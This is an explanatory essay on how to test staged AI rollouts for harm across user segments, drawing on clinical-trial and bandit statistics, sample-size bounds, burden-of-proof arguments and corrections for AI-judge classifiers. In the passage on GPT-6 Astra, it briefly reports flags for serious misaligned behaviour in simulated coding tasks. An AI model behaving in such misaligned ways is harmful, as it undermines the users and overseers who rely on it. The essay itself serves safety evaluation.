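# What a staged AI rollout should test for: any harmful user segment, the worst segment, or average harm

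## Staged rollouts, user segments and the clinical-trial idea

In a staged rollout, the developer releases an AI system to some users first, watches what happens, and widens access as evidence comes in. At the end of each stage, somebody has to decide whether to continue.

Suppose a company has built an assistant that can send email and buy things on a user's behalf. In the first stage, reviewers check 10,000 sessions and judge 60 of them (0.6 percent) harmful because, for example, the assistant ordered the wrong thing or sent a private message to a stranger. The company had decided beforehand to expand the rollout if the rate stayed under 1 percent, so the assistant appears ready for more people. An analyst then splits the same sessions by type of user.

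| Users | Sessions | Share of all sessions | Harmful sessions | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 6,000 | 60% | 24 | 0.4% |
| Office workers | 2,500 | 25% | 15 | 0.6% |
| Students | 1,200 | 12% | 6 | 0.5% |
| Retired people | 300 | 3% | 15 | 5.0% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 100% | 60 | 0.6% |

One in twenty sessions goes wrong for retired people, more than eight times the average rate. They account for so few sessions that they barely raise the average, which would be 0.46 percent without them.

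Whether the company should widen access depends on which test it meant to apply. A *segment* is a group of users, fixed in advance unless stated otherwise, whose harm the company measures separately. Its *share* is the fraction of all sessions that comes from it. Its *harm rate* is the fraction of its sessions that reviewers judge harmful, or its average harm score where reviewers grade harm. *Average harm* is the harm rate over all users, with each segment weighted by its share. The 1 percent in the example is an *average limit*, the highest average harm allowed in the rollout. A company can also set a *segment limit*, the highest harm rate allowed in any one segment, which may differ from the average limit. If the segment limit here were 2 percent, retired people would exceed it and count as a *harmful segment*, so the rollout would fail the segment test even though it met the average limit.

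Designers of clinical trials face a similar problem, except that they look for benefit rather than harm. A drug may help some kinds of patient and do nothing for others, and they have to find this out with a limited number of patients. They use statistics that distinguish three easily confused questions: whether any group benefits, which group benefits most, and whether patients benefit on average. A company looking for harm can use these distinctions too, though some need adjusting.

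### How companies staged releases in 2026

Anthropic sorted users by trust when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. In early April 2026 it gave the model to roughly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so they could search their own code for security flaws. On 2 June it announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new organisation had to meet the company's security requirements, and each maintained code where a successful attack could be catastrophic. The second group included industries the first had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic delayed general release until it had safeguards against misuse that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built.

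OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also went to trusted organisations first, but at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request on 25 June and called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A day later, OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that OpenAI had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether its safeguards constrained misuse while still letting legitimate users do normal work. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the wider release on 9 July, less than two weeks after the preview began.

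Price determined who first got access to Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, which can browse the web, send email and make purchases. They launched in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to the $20 plan, and to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). The company said it did this because work with the first subscribers had made Dots more reliable and its models had become cheaper to run. It described those first subscribers as power users and eager early adopters.

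Early adopters are a poor sample of everybody else, so the first stage may not predict the second. In the invented example, suppose retired people made up 20 percent of sessions at the next stage instead of 3 percent, and no segment's harm rate changed. Average harm would rise to about 1.4 percent, well over the limit, even though the first stage had been comfortably under it.

Companies sometimes select users by several criteria at once. In November, OpenAI began letting Dots pay for purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. According to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), the feature is available only to Pro subscribers in the United States who are 18 or older and hold an eligible American card.

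These rules determine who gets access, but the published conditions for widening it mostly concern what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, stayed below the threshold. GPT-6 Astra crossed it in September, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the measures that followed: stronger safeguards before release, a small group of testers for the most advanced cybersecurity work, and broader refusals for accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

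The evidence released with Astra's launch mostly compares it with the previous model across all users or tasks together. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, for instance, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions users under 18, for whom Astra applies age-appropriate boundaries "more consistently", but gives no maximum harm rate for them. *Path to Astra* and the announcements for GPT-5.6 and Project Glasswing don't state a harm limit for any segment either. OpenAI puts detailed test results in separate system cards, and companies may well track harm by segment internally, but they don't announce it as a condition for going ahead.

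This approach is reasonable enough for a model that can break into a power company's computers, since most of the people the model could hurt are not its users. The approach gives much less guidance on an assistant that spends retired people's money.

### Bandit problems

A company checking its user segments can review only so many sessions, so it has to choose how to divide them among groups such as developers and students. Statisticians study choices like this as *bandit problems*, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines. Each machine pays out random amounts around its own long-run average, which the gambler can learn about only by playing.

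Each machine is an *arm*, and its long-run average payout is its *mean*. In a rollout, an arm is a segment, one play is one reviewed session from that segment, and the mean is the segment's harm rate. Sampling is adaptive when the results so far influence which arm to try next.

In the textbook version, the gambler wants to earn as much as possible, and so must divide the plays between machines that look good and machines not yet understood. In *pure exploration*, payouts along the way do not matter, and the gambler is judged only on the answer given at the end. *Adaptive Identification of Populations with Treatment Benefit in Clinical Trials* (Curth, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) points out that in a trial, earning corresponds to doing the most good for the patients taking part, and pure exploration to reaching the right conclusion about the treatment. A rollout resembles pure exploration,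 because the point of an early stage is to learn whether there should be a later one. But harm during that stage still matters, because every harmful session in the sample affects a real person.

The goal of a bandit problem can be to find the arm with the highest mean or to list all the arms whose means exceed some *threshold*. The second kind is called a *thresholding bandit*. In *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016) compare the first kind to a contest and the second to an exam. A contest has a set number of winners however good the field is, while everyone above the pass mark passes an exam, which might be all the candidates or none. They argue that the exam is often the more useful model. For example, they say a factory should keep every machine that earns more than it costs to run, not only its best one.

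The definition also allows for near misses. Write τ for the threshold and ε for a chosen precision. The answer is correct if it includes every arm with a mean of at least τ + ε and leaves out every arm with a mean below τ − ε. Arms between those values may be included or left out. With a threshold of 2 percent and a precision of half a percentage point, either choice would be correct for a segment at 2.3 percent. Leaving out a segment at 5 percent would be an error, and a single error of this kind makes the whole answer wrong. The threshold can also differ from arm to arm without making the problem harder, so a company could hold children's sessions to a stricter limit than adults'.

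The test also needs a rule for when to stop sampling. Under a *fixed budget*, the tester sets the number of samples in advance and tries to make an error as unlikely as possible. A company with money to review 10,000 sessions before a launch date is in this position. Under *fixed confidence*, the tester sets an acceptable probability of error, perhaps 5 percent, and tries to reach it with as few samples as possible. This describes a company that will launch whenever it is sure enough. Locatelli and colleagues stress that mathematical results for one setting do not in general transfer to the other.

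Clinical trials face both constraints at once. Regulators usually require a cap on the probability of a false discovery, and patients are scarce. Confirmatory trials usually enroll 300 to 3,000 people, according to Curth and colleagues. A popular AI product can produce that many sessions in minutes, but it may not have enough sessions that a competent person has reviewed. The shortage may be worse for small segments, such as the retired people in the example, who supplied 300 sessions.

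### What trials usually need to find out

Curth and colleagues consider a population divided into non-overlapping groups, which are chosen before the trial begins. Each group has a share of the population and a treatment effect, meaning the average difference in outcomes between patients who get the new drug and patients who get the established one. Researchers can change which groups they recruit from as results arrive.

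A clinical trial usually seeks any groups that benefit, within a limited budget, and doesn't need to find the group that benefits most. If a drug helps patients with either of two mutations, doctors should be able to prescribe it for both, even if one group gains twice as much as the other. Including the second group lowers the average effect among the people treated, but it is still the better result because more patients benefit. So the trial is an exam in the sense above, and a group passes if the drug's effect on it is greater than zero.

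The other observation is that benefit need only be shown *on average* over the chosen groups. A set of groups counts as good if

(sum of share × effect over the chosen groups) ÷ (sum of their shares) > 0.

A positive average effect is a weaker requirement than a positive effect in every group, because the average can be positive while some groups gain nothing. Researchers often test only the average because their trials are too small to test each group separately, and pooling lets patients from different groups count towards one conclusion. But a group that gains nothing can then be included in a positive conclusion because the other groups benefit, as happened in the simulations that Curth and colleagues ran.

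### Two ways to carry this over to harm

Researchers run clinical trials hoping to find a benefit, but a company running a staged rollout has to watch for harm. To use clinical-trial methods, the company must first specify what corresponds to the benefit in a rollout, and there are two natural candidates.

**Benefit as a safety margin.** The effect here is a segment's safety margin, which is the harm limit minus the segment's harm rate. With a limit of 2 percent, software developers, whose harm rate is 0.4 percent, have a margin of 1.6 percentage points. Retired people, whose harm rate is 5 percent, have a margin of −3. Looking for groups that benefit, as in a clinical trial, then means looking for segments safe enough to receive the system. The segments that receive it at a given stage are the *release set*.

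The preference for any group over the best group also suits AI rollouts, since a company has no reason to serve only its safest segment when others are also safe enough. The averaging carries over arithmetically, because the share-weighted average of (limit − harm rate) is above zero exactly when average harm over the release set is below the limit. Against the average limit of 1 percent, the four segments in the example have margins of 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and −4 points. Their weighted average is +0.4, so a release set of all four passes, even with retired people included.

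It is less clear that the *reason* for accepting an average carries over. A patient in a group that rides along gets a drug that works no better than the old one. A user in a segment with a negative margin suffers more harm than the limit allows. Medicine itself does not always average when the quantity is harm. Lee, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Constrained Learning for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, propose a design for early trials that look for the right dose, and they cap toxicity in each subgroup separately:

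P(average toxicity in subgroup *s* ≤ ζ) ≥ 1 − δₛ, for every subgroup *s*.

Here ζ is the highest tolerable toxicity and δₛ is the accepted risk of exceeding it in that subgroup. One of their reasons for treating subgroups separately is that patients with some cancers tolerated a drug combination that patients with renal cell carcinoma, a kidney cancer, did not. A good average across cancers would not have meant that the kidney cancer patients could tolerate the combination.

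**Harm as the thing to discover.** The effect can instead be the harm rate minus the segment limit. A discovery is then a segment that should stop the rollout. Again, one is enough, and the company doesn't need to know whether it is the worst.

If several segments together have a harm rate above the segment limit, at least one of them must be above it, so pooled sessions can prove that a harmful segment exists without showing which one it is. A pooled rate below the limit does not rule out a harmful segment, as the retired people in the example show.

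Looking for segments that are safe enough and looking for a harmful segment are different tasks, even though both compare the same harm rates with the same limit. The difference is clearest when there is little evidence. Suppose the company has reviewed 40 sessions from blind users and found no harm. There would be about a 13 percent chance of this result if their true harm rate were 5 percent, and about a 45 percent chance if it were 2 percent. A company that must show a segment is safe before including it would therefore make blind users wait, while a company that stops only when it finds harm would continue the rollout.

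A clinical trial caps the probability of a false discovery, and whom that cap protects depends on what counts as a discovery. If the discovery is that a segment is safe, a 5 percent cap protects users by limiting how often the company releases the system to people it will harm. If the discovery is that a segment is harmful, the same cap limits false alarms, in which the company declares a harmful segment when none exists. This mainly protects the company from stopping the rollout unnecessarily, so users need a separate guarantee against the false all-clear, in which the company declares that no segment is harmful when one is.

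## Four questions a rollout can ask, and what each costs to answer

A company pays for a guarantee against false all-clears in reviewed sessions, and the price depends heavily on what it wants to know. Number the segments from 1 to K, and write sᵢ for the share of segment i and hᵢ for its harm rate. Let L be the average limit and τ the segment limit. The company might ask any of four questions:

1. Is average harm below the average limit? In symbols, is Σ sᵢhᵢ < L?
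2. Is any segment above the segment limit? Is the largest hᵢ > τ?
3. Which segments are above it? List every i with hᵢ > τ.
4. Which segment is worst? Name the i with the largest hᵢ.

The answers can differ, as the table shows for ten segments of equal size, with both limits at 2 percent.

| Harm rates | Average below 2%? | Any segment above 2%? | Which are above? | Which is worst? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
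| All ten at 1% | Yes (1%) | No | None | Ten-way tie |
| One at 5%, nine at 1% | Yes (1.4%) | Yes | One | The one at 5% |
| One at 5%, one at 4.5%, eight at 1% | Yes (1.75%) | Yes | Two | The one at 5% |
| One at 1.5%, nine at 0.5% | Yes (0.6%) | No | None | The one at 1.5% |

All four rows pass the average test, but two contain harmful segments. The last row's worst segment is under the limit, so identifying it gives the company no reason to stop the rollout. Answering one question sometimes answers another. For example, a complete list of harmful segments also shows whether there are any.

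Bandit researchers treat these as separate problems. Besides the best-arm and thresholding problems, *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (Degenne, 2023) describes "positivity", which means deciding whether all arms clear a threshold. *A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem* (Tabata, Nakamura and colleagues, 2019) studies the same question with losses instead of rewards, and one of its motivations is cancer diagnosis. A Raman image, a kind of chemical scan, typically has 10,000 to 40,000 points, and each takes one to ten seconds to measure. Someone who only needs to know whether the tissue contains cancer can stop at the first cancerous point, but has to check all of the tissue before declaring it healthy.

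### How much evidence one session provides

Suppose a segment's true harm rate is 5 percent, and the company wants to establish that it is above 2 percent. A harmful session is 2.5 times as likely at a rate of 5 percent as at 2 percent, so each one is evidence for the higher rate. Statisticians measure its strength by the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln 2.5, or 0.916. A harmless session is slightly more likely at the lower rate, and counts −0.0311. Since 5 percent of the sessions are harmful, the average session contributes

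0.05 × 0.916 − 0.95 × 0.0311 ≈ 0.0163.

This average is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, written d(5%, 2%). In general, d(x, y) is the average evidence per session against a harm rate of y when the true rate is x:

d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

It is zero when the two rates are equal. When the rates are close, it grows roughly with the square of their difference, so halving the difference makes them about four times as hard to tell apart.

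The company also needs to know how much evidence is enough. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, give a minimum for any test that must be right with a set probability, whatever the true rates are. Imagine a different set of harm rates, h′, for which the correct answer would be different. If the test may err with probability δ, and it reviews nᵢ sessions from segment i on average, then

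Σ nᵢ d(hᵢ, h′ᵢ) ≥ (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ).

The inequality must hold for every such h′. With a 5 percent chance of error, the right-hand side is 0.9 × ln 19, or 2.65. At 1 percent it is 4.50, so the stricter standard raises every minimum given below by about 70 percent.

### Why finding harm and ruling it out cost different amounts

*Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* (Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier, 2018) works out what this requirement implies for testing whether the lowest of several means is below a threshold. For harm, the company needs the same test in the other direction, to check whether the highest harm rate is above the limit.

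If only one segment is harmful, the correct answer is yes, and it would change to no if that segment's rate fell to just under the limit while everything else stayed the same. Only sessions from that segment can rule this out, since the other segments would look the same either way. The plan that needs the fewest sessions therefore takes them all from that segment. If several segments are harmful, the answer would change only if all of them fell below the limit, so strong evidence that any one is above it is enough. Sampling the worst segment provides that evidence fastest.

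Now suppose no segment is harmful. The correct answer is no, and it would change if even one segment's rate rose above the limit. A thousand harmless sessions with students can't rule out a problem among retired people. Each segment needs its own evidence, so the costs add up. With N for the average number of sessions and a 5 percent chance of error:

- if a harmful segment exists, N ≥ 2.65 ÷ d(h_max, τ), where h_max is the highest harm rate;
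- if none exists, N ≥ 2.65 × Σ 1/d(hᵢ, τ), summed over all segments.

Tabata and colleagues prove a matching pair of bounds for yes-or-no outcomes. They allow for near misses by setting two limits instead of one.

### Ten segments, one limit

The example again has ten equal segments, a limit of 2 percent and a 5 percent chance of error. If one segment is at 5 percent, detecting that a harmful segment exists takes at least 2.65 ÷ 0.0163, or about 163 sessions. The other nine segments don't affect this minimum as long as none is above 5 percent.

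If all ten segments are at 1 percent, each session provides much less evidence, because 1 percent is closer to the limit than 5 percent is. Here d(1%, 2%) is 0.00312, so clearing one segment takes about 850 sessions and clearing all ten takes about 8,500.

Showing that the *average* harm is below 2 percent takes 850 sessions in total, because the company can draw sessions at random from all users and treat the whole user base as a single arm whose mean is the average harm. The total doesn't depend on the number of segments. With a hundred segments at 1 percent, it would still be 850, while clearing every segment would take 85,000.

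Listing the harmful segments takes nearly as many sessions as a full all-clear, even when a harmful segment exists. With one segment at 5 percent and nine at 1 percent, the company has to determine whether each of the ten is above or below the limit. That takes 163 sessions for the first segment and 850 for each of the others, a total of about 7,800.

Naming the worst segment involves a different comparison, because the limit drops out and the segments compete with one another. Suppose the two worst are at 5 percent and 4.5 percent. The nearest situation with a different answer is one where both are at about 4.75 percent and the second is very slightly ahead. If a normal distribution approximates the outcomes, the formula from Garivier and Kaufmann gives a minimum of

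2.65 × 8σ² ÷ (0.05 − 0.045)²,

where σ², the variance of a single session, is about 0.045. That comes to roughly 38,000 sessions, more than 200 times what it takes to detect that a harmful segment exists. Ruling out the other eight segments, at 1 percent, adds fewer than a thousand.

| Harm rates | Average below 2%? | Any segment above 2%? | Which are above? | Which is worst? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
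| All ten at 1% | 850 | 8,500 | 8,500 | No answer |
| One at 5%, nine at 1% | 2,600 | 163 | 7,800 | 1,600 |
| One at 5%, one at 4.5%, eight at 1% | 16,000 | 163 | 7,200 | 39,000 |

These are minimum numbers of sessions, and the average column is for sessions drawn without regard to segment. Finding the worst segment doesn't always take the most sessions. When one segment is far worse than the rest, as in the second row, identifying it takes about 1,600. The third row requires so many because the two worst segments are close, and with an exact tie no number of sessions would be enough.

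The average test can also need many sessions. In the third row the average is 1.75 percent, so near the limit that the test needs 16,000 sessions. For the same reason, clearing a single segment at 1.9 percent would take about 102,000. Trial designers handle this by choosing the smallest effect that would matter to patients and making the trial large enough to detect it, as Curth and colleagues explain. A company could likewise decide how far above the limit a segment must be before missing it would be a serious failure, or set a looser segment limit so that showing every segment is below it takes a practical number of sessions.

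### Why real tests need more sessions

All these figures are lower bounds. The figure of 163 is especially optimistic because it assumes the tester goes straight to the harmful segment, and a real company doesn't know which segment that is. If it divides its reviews evenly among ten segments, it needs at least about 1,630 sessions to collect 163 from the right one, which is still less than a fifth of the number needed for a full all-clear. Random sampling requires more reviews when the harmful segment is small. If retired people supply 3 percent of sessions, the company would have to review about 5,400 sessions to collect 163 of theirs.

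Adaptive sampling can shorten the search, but can't remove the need for it. *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (Li and Cheung, 2026) splits the samples needed to find one arm above a threshold into two parts. Some are needed to confirm that a promising arm is above the threshold, and their number rises as the permitted error falls. The rest are needed for the search. Their number depends on all the arms, and the tester still needs them however much error is acceptable. The search takes fewer samples when several arms are above the threshold, because the tester is then more likely to come across one early.

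Simulations support this. Kaufmann and colleagues tested ten arms with means spaced evenly on both sides of the threshold. Their best method needed roughly the theoretical minimum number of samples plus a fixed extra number. None of the runs in their main experiments gave a wrong answer, which they take as a sign that their stopping rules are still too cautious. A company using such rules would collect more data than it needs for the level of certainty it chose.

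A fixed budget makes the search harder still. Degenne compares each method with an ideal tester who knows the true means and divides the budget accordingly. When the question is whether any arm is past the threshold, every method has situations in which its error probability falls up to K times more slowly than the ideal tester's. By this worst-case measure, no method beats dividing the samples evenly, because the harmful arm could be any of the K and a tester with a fixed budget can't get more samples after discovering which one needed them. Adaptive sampling may still help a great deal in ordinary cases.

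Finding the worst segment carries a smaller penalty, but it is also unavoidable. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, prove that a tester who doesn't know in advance how hard the problem is will, in some cases, need more sessions by a factor proportional to the logarithm of K. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, shows that with three or more segments, no single method can match the ideal tester on every problem. For ten segments with normally distributed harm scores, the proof implies that any method will need at least 1.8 times as many sessions as the ideal tester on some problem. But according to *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026), the fixed-budget and fixed-confidence settings differ only by logarithmic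 factors for this question.

Even the simple average test needs more sessions if the company sets its sample size beforehand. Telling an average of 1 percent from one of 2 percent, with a 5 percent chance of error in each direction, then takes about 1,600 sessions. A test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough takes 850 on average. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) describes the classic version of this saving, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. When a tester must choose between two fully specified possibilities and wants a very small chance of error, stopping early cuts the average sample to about a quarter of the fixed size. The paper also shows that the saving can disappear when the tester doesn't know the possible means in advance.

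### Which question is worth paying for

If the company has promised only that average harm will be low, it should test only the average. Finding the worst segment or examining each one would use sessions to answer questions that the promise doesn't depend on. Whether the promise is adequate is a separate question.

Looking for any harmful segment is a good use of a small number of sessions when serious harm is plausible. The test can quickly detect a segment far above the limit, and the company can then stop the rollout without knowing how the other segments are doing. It usually also learns which segment has the problem. Tabata and colleagues point out that, when the permitted error is very small, identifying one bad arm takes no more samples than establishing that one exists. But a company that wants to announce that *no* segment is harmful should plan for the thousands of sessions this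 requires, rather than the few hundred that might expose a problem.

Knowing the worst segment is useful when engineers can repair the system for only one group at a time and have to decide where to start, or when the company must report its highest harm rate, to a regulator for instance. Neither situation seems to justify 38,000 sessions. Engineers who start with the segment at 4.5 percent instead of the one at 5 percent make a very small mistake. The company can instead look for any segment within, say, one percentage point of the worst, a version of the problem that bandit researchers also study. And a regulator probably cares more about whether the highest rate is near 5 percent or near 2 percent than about which of two groups has it.

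### The reversed burden of proof

In the method Curth and colleagues propose for finding groups that benefit from a drug, a trial succeeds only if it proves a benefit in at least one group before it reaches its limit on patients. Otherwise the trial fails and can't be used to approve the drug. The drug may still work, but its maker has the burden of proving that it does.

A company that sets out to find harm reverses this arrangement, perhaps without meaning to. If its budget runs out before it finds a harmful segment, the natural next step is to widen access, even though the same lack of evidence would hold back a drug.

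Suppose a company reviews 1,000 sessions, 100 from each of ten segments. In one segment, 5 percent of sessions are harmful, and in the rest, 1 percent are. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm under 5 percent, the company declares a segment harmful only if at least 7 of its 100 reviewed sessions are harmful. This rule will miss the 5 percent segment about 77 percent of the time. The company will then most likely report that it tested every segment and found none above the limit, which would be accurate but very weak evidence that the product was safe for everyone.

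If the company instead required proof that a segment's harm rate was *below* 2 percent, it would release the product to nobody. It takes at least 149 sessions, all without harm, to rule out a 2 percent harm rate with a 5 percent chance of error, so 100 sessions could never be enough.

The two rules also divide the permitted error differently. A false alarm can start in any of the ten segments, so the company has to split its 5 percent allowance among them. A false all-clear happens only if the company wrongly clears every harmful segment, so each segment can have the full 5 percent. Tabata and colleagues use a stopping rule that reflects this difference, requiring stronger evidence to call an arm bad than to dismiss it. That makes sense for controlling errors, but an all-clear can still take a lot of data because every arm has to be dismissed.

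Regulators of potentially dangerous products often put the burden of proof on the producer. *Is scientific assessment a scientific discipline*, a reflection paper on the European Food Safety Authority, contrasts food with medicine. A drug company has to reject the hypothesis that its product has no effect, whereas a food company has to reject the hypothesis that its product has one. *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment* describes the same reversal in European procedures that require approval before sale, where authorities can treat a substance as hazardous until the business selling it proves otherwise. An AI company that tests its own product has a similar conflict of interest because it both gathers the evidence and profits from the release, so it has little reason to keep looking for harm once the budget for it runs out.

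Reversing the burden exposes real people to harm, because the evidence comes from their use of the product. Clearing ten segments at 1 percent takes at least 8,500 sessions, and about 85 of them will be harmful. Food regulators generally don't expect a safety study in humans before a product goes on sale, because they consider it unethical. A company can do some of its testing with simulated users or paid volunteers, but they may not behave like the segment they represent. Reversing the burden would also cause delays, especially for small segments, which take longest to produce enough sessions.

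The European *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* offers a compromise. It presumes harm at the stage of field studies, after simpler tests have failed to exclude a risk. It also warns that when a conventional study fails to disprove "no effect", people often take the result to mean there are no effects at all. A company could likewise screen every segment with a simple test, then require proof of safety wherever the screening leaves a real doubt. For that to work, it would have to treat having too few sessions as a doubt, not a pass.

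## Defining segments, measuring harm and checking results as they arrive

The session counts above apply only if the company knows which segment each session belongs to and whether it was harmful. The company has to define segments and harm before testing starts, and a poor definition of either can hide a harmful segment no matter how many sessions reviewers read.

### Choosing segments

Segments are most useful when they separate people the system is likely to harm from people it isn't. A company can easily record region, language and age, but what people use the system for, and how vulnerable they are, may matter more.

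In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). A conversation counted as high-risk if any answer in it scored 3 or less. Between 21 and 26 percent of the health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country.

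Age and gender predicted little about risk. In three of the countries, women's and men's conversations were about equally risky, but in Nigeria 28 percent of women's conversations were high-risk, compared with 10 percent of men's. The purpose of the conversation predicted much more. Questions about managing a medical condition were high-risk 40 to 48 percent of the time, compared with 8 to 12 percent for general health information.

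The researchers then gave the judge the details each user had revealed in earlier conversations, such as an ulcer or past surgery, and asked whether the same answers were safe for that person. They could do this for 5,657 conversations.

| Country | Conversations | High-risk, user unknown | High-risk, user known |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% |
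| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% |

About one in four conversations that had looked low-risk became high-risk. Fitness advice changed most, from 28–38 percent high-risk to 55–68 percent, because exercise or fasting that suits a healthy adult can harm someone who is ill. Age began to matter too, probably because older users had disclosed more illnesses and medicines.

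These are risk ratings, and nobody checked whether users came to harm. The volunteers were crowdworkers, and the conversations in the table were riskier than average even before the judge knew the user. But an earlier experiment had similar results. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked health and finance professionals to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, based on debt, isolation, illness and technical skill. An AI judge rated answers from three leading models with and without seeing the client's profile. For highly vulnerable clients, answers that scored 5 out of 7 without the profile scored only 3 with it. For clients of low vulnerability, scores stayed the same or rose slightly. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Roy Chowdhury and Garimella borrowed this scoring method.

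A company should therefore define segments by use first, and by vulnerability where it has the information. The drawback of getting that information is that the company must read and keep more of what users have told it about their health or money.

The company also has to decide how many segments it has enough sessions to test. Four regions, three age bands and five uses make 60 combinations. If each has a harm rate of 1 percent and the limit is 2 percent, clearing them all takes at least 51,000 sessions. It could instead test 12 overlapping segments, one for each region, age band and use, with every session counting towards three of them. If sessions are spread evenly, about 4,250 would be enough.

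Testing overlapping segments separately can miss harm concentrated among people who belong to both. Suppose retired Portuguese speakers have a harm rate of 10 percent, and make up a tenth of all retired people and a tenth of all Portuguese speakers. If everyone else has a rate of 0.5 percent, both larger segments have a rate of 1.45 percent and pass. The company can also test a few combinations where experts expect trouble, such as retired people asking about medication. It can still split the permitted false-alarm rate among segments that overlap. But the segments' shares of all sessions no longer add up to 100 percent, so the company should calculate average harm directly from the sessions.

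Some segments are hard to observe. Few companies know which users are in debt, and a stand-in such as "asks about loans" also includes many who aren't. If 30 percent of that group are in debt and have a harm rate of 5 percent, while the rest have a rate of 0.5 percent, the group's overall rate is 1.85 percent and it passes. Many users also reveal nothing useful. In Nigeria, the researchers had earlier material from which to build a profile for only 19 percent of the health conversations. Users the company can't classify should form their own segment, with its own limit.

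### Harm compared with what

The examples so far have used an absolute standard, a fixed harm limit. A company could instead compare the new system with the old one, or with having no system.

These comparisons can lead to opposite decisions. If the new assistant harms retired people in 5 percent of sessions and the old one did so in 6 percent, the new one exceeds a 2 percent limit, but stopping the rollout leaves retired people with the more harmful assistant. If the rate instead rises from 0.2 to 1.8 percent, the new assistant passes even though it causes harm nine times as often as the old one.

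To compare two systems fairly, the company needs a *control group* of randomly chosen users who stay on the old version. Both groups then experience the same outside events, such as a wave of scam emails that would cause any assistant to make mistakes. But both harm rates are now uncertain, so the company needs roughly four times as many sessions, split evenly between the groups, to get the same precision when the rates are similar.

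Comparing the assistant with no system is harder still, because people without the assistant have no sessions to review. The company would have to put some people on a waiting list at random and measure outcomes for everyone, such as money lost or doctor's visits missed. The results could differ greatly between segments. Someone with a good doctor nearby may lose little by going without a chatbot's medical advice, while someone far from a clinic may have no other source of advice. Bad advice is also more dangerous for the person far from a clinic, who has nobody to correct it.

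For a first release, an absolute limit is the practical choice. For an upgrade, the company can require that each segment meet the limit and that none become worse off by more than a set margin.

### Who judges a session harmful

Expert reviewers are slow and expensive, but users can report harm themselves. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) discusses how to combine such reports over time, so that an unusual number from one subgroup prompts an inquiry. Reports help show where to look, but they can't be used to calculate a harm rate, since many people never report a problem or don't realise they have one.

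That leaves automatic classifiers, often another language model. A classifier can read every session, but when harm is rare, most of what it flags may be harmless. Suppose it catches 90 percent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones. In 10,000 sessions with a true harm rate of 0.5 percent:

| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 45 |
| Harmless | 9,950 | 199 |
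| Total | 10,000 | 244 |

The apparent harm rate is 2.44 percent, which is almost five times the true rate and above a 2 percent limit. Fewer than one in five flags are correct.

If the company knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an adjustment of this kind, which in its standard form is

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate).

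Here that gives (2.44 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or 0.5 percent, which is the true rate. But the result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the company believed that rate was 1.5 percent, it would estimate the harm rate at 1.06 percent, more than twice the true rate. Measuring the false-positive rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 sessions that people have checked and found harmless. The correction also becomes less stable as the classifier gets worse. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), its variance grows with one over the square of the denominator, and using one set of error rates for several comparisons can greatly magnify bias.

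Classifier errors are a particular danger when comparing segments. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that AI judges remain sensitive to language. If the classifier wrongly flags 4 percent of harmless sessions in Portuguese, and the company corrects for only 2 percent, Portuguese speakers will appear to have a harm rate of 2.8 percent when the true rate is 0.5 percent. A classifier that misses harm in Portuguese would make the rate look too low. The company should measure error rates separately in each segment, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a correction that allows them to vary.

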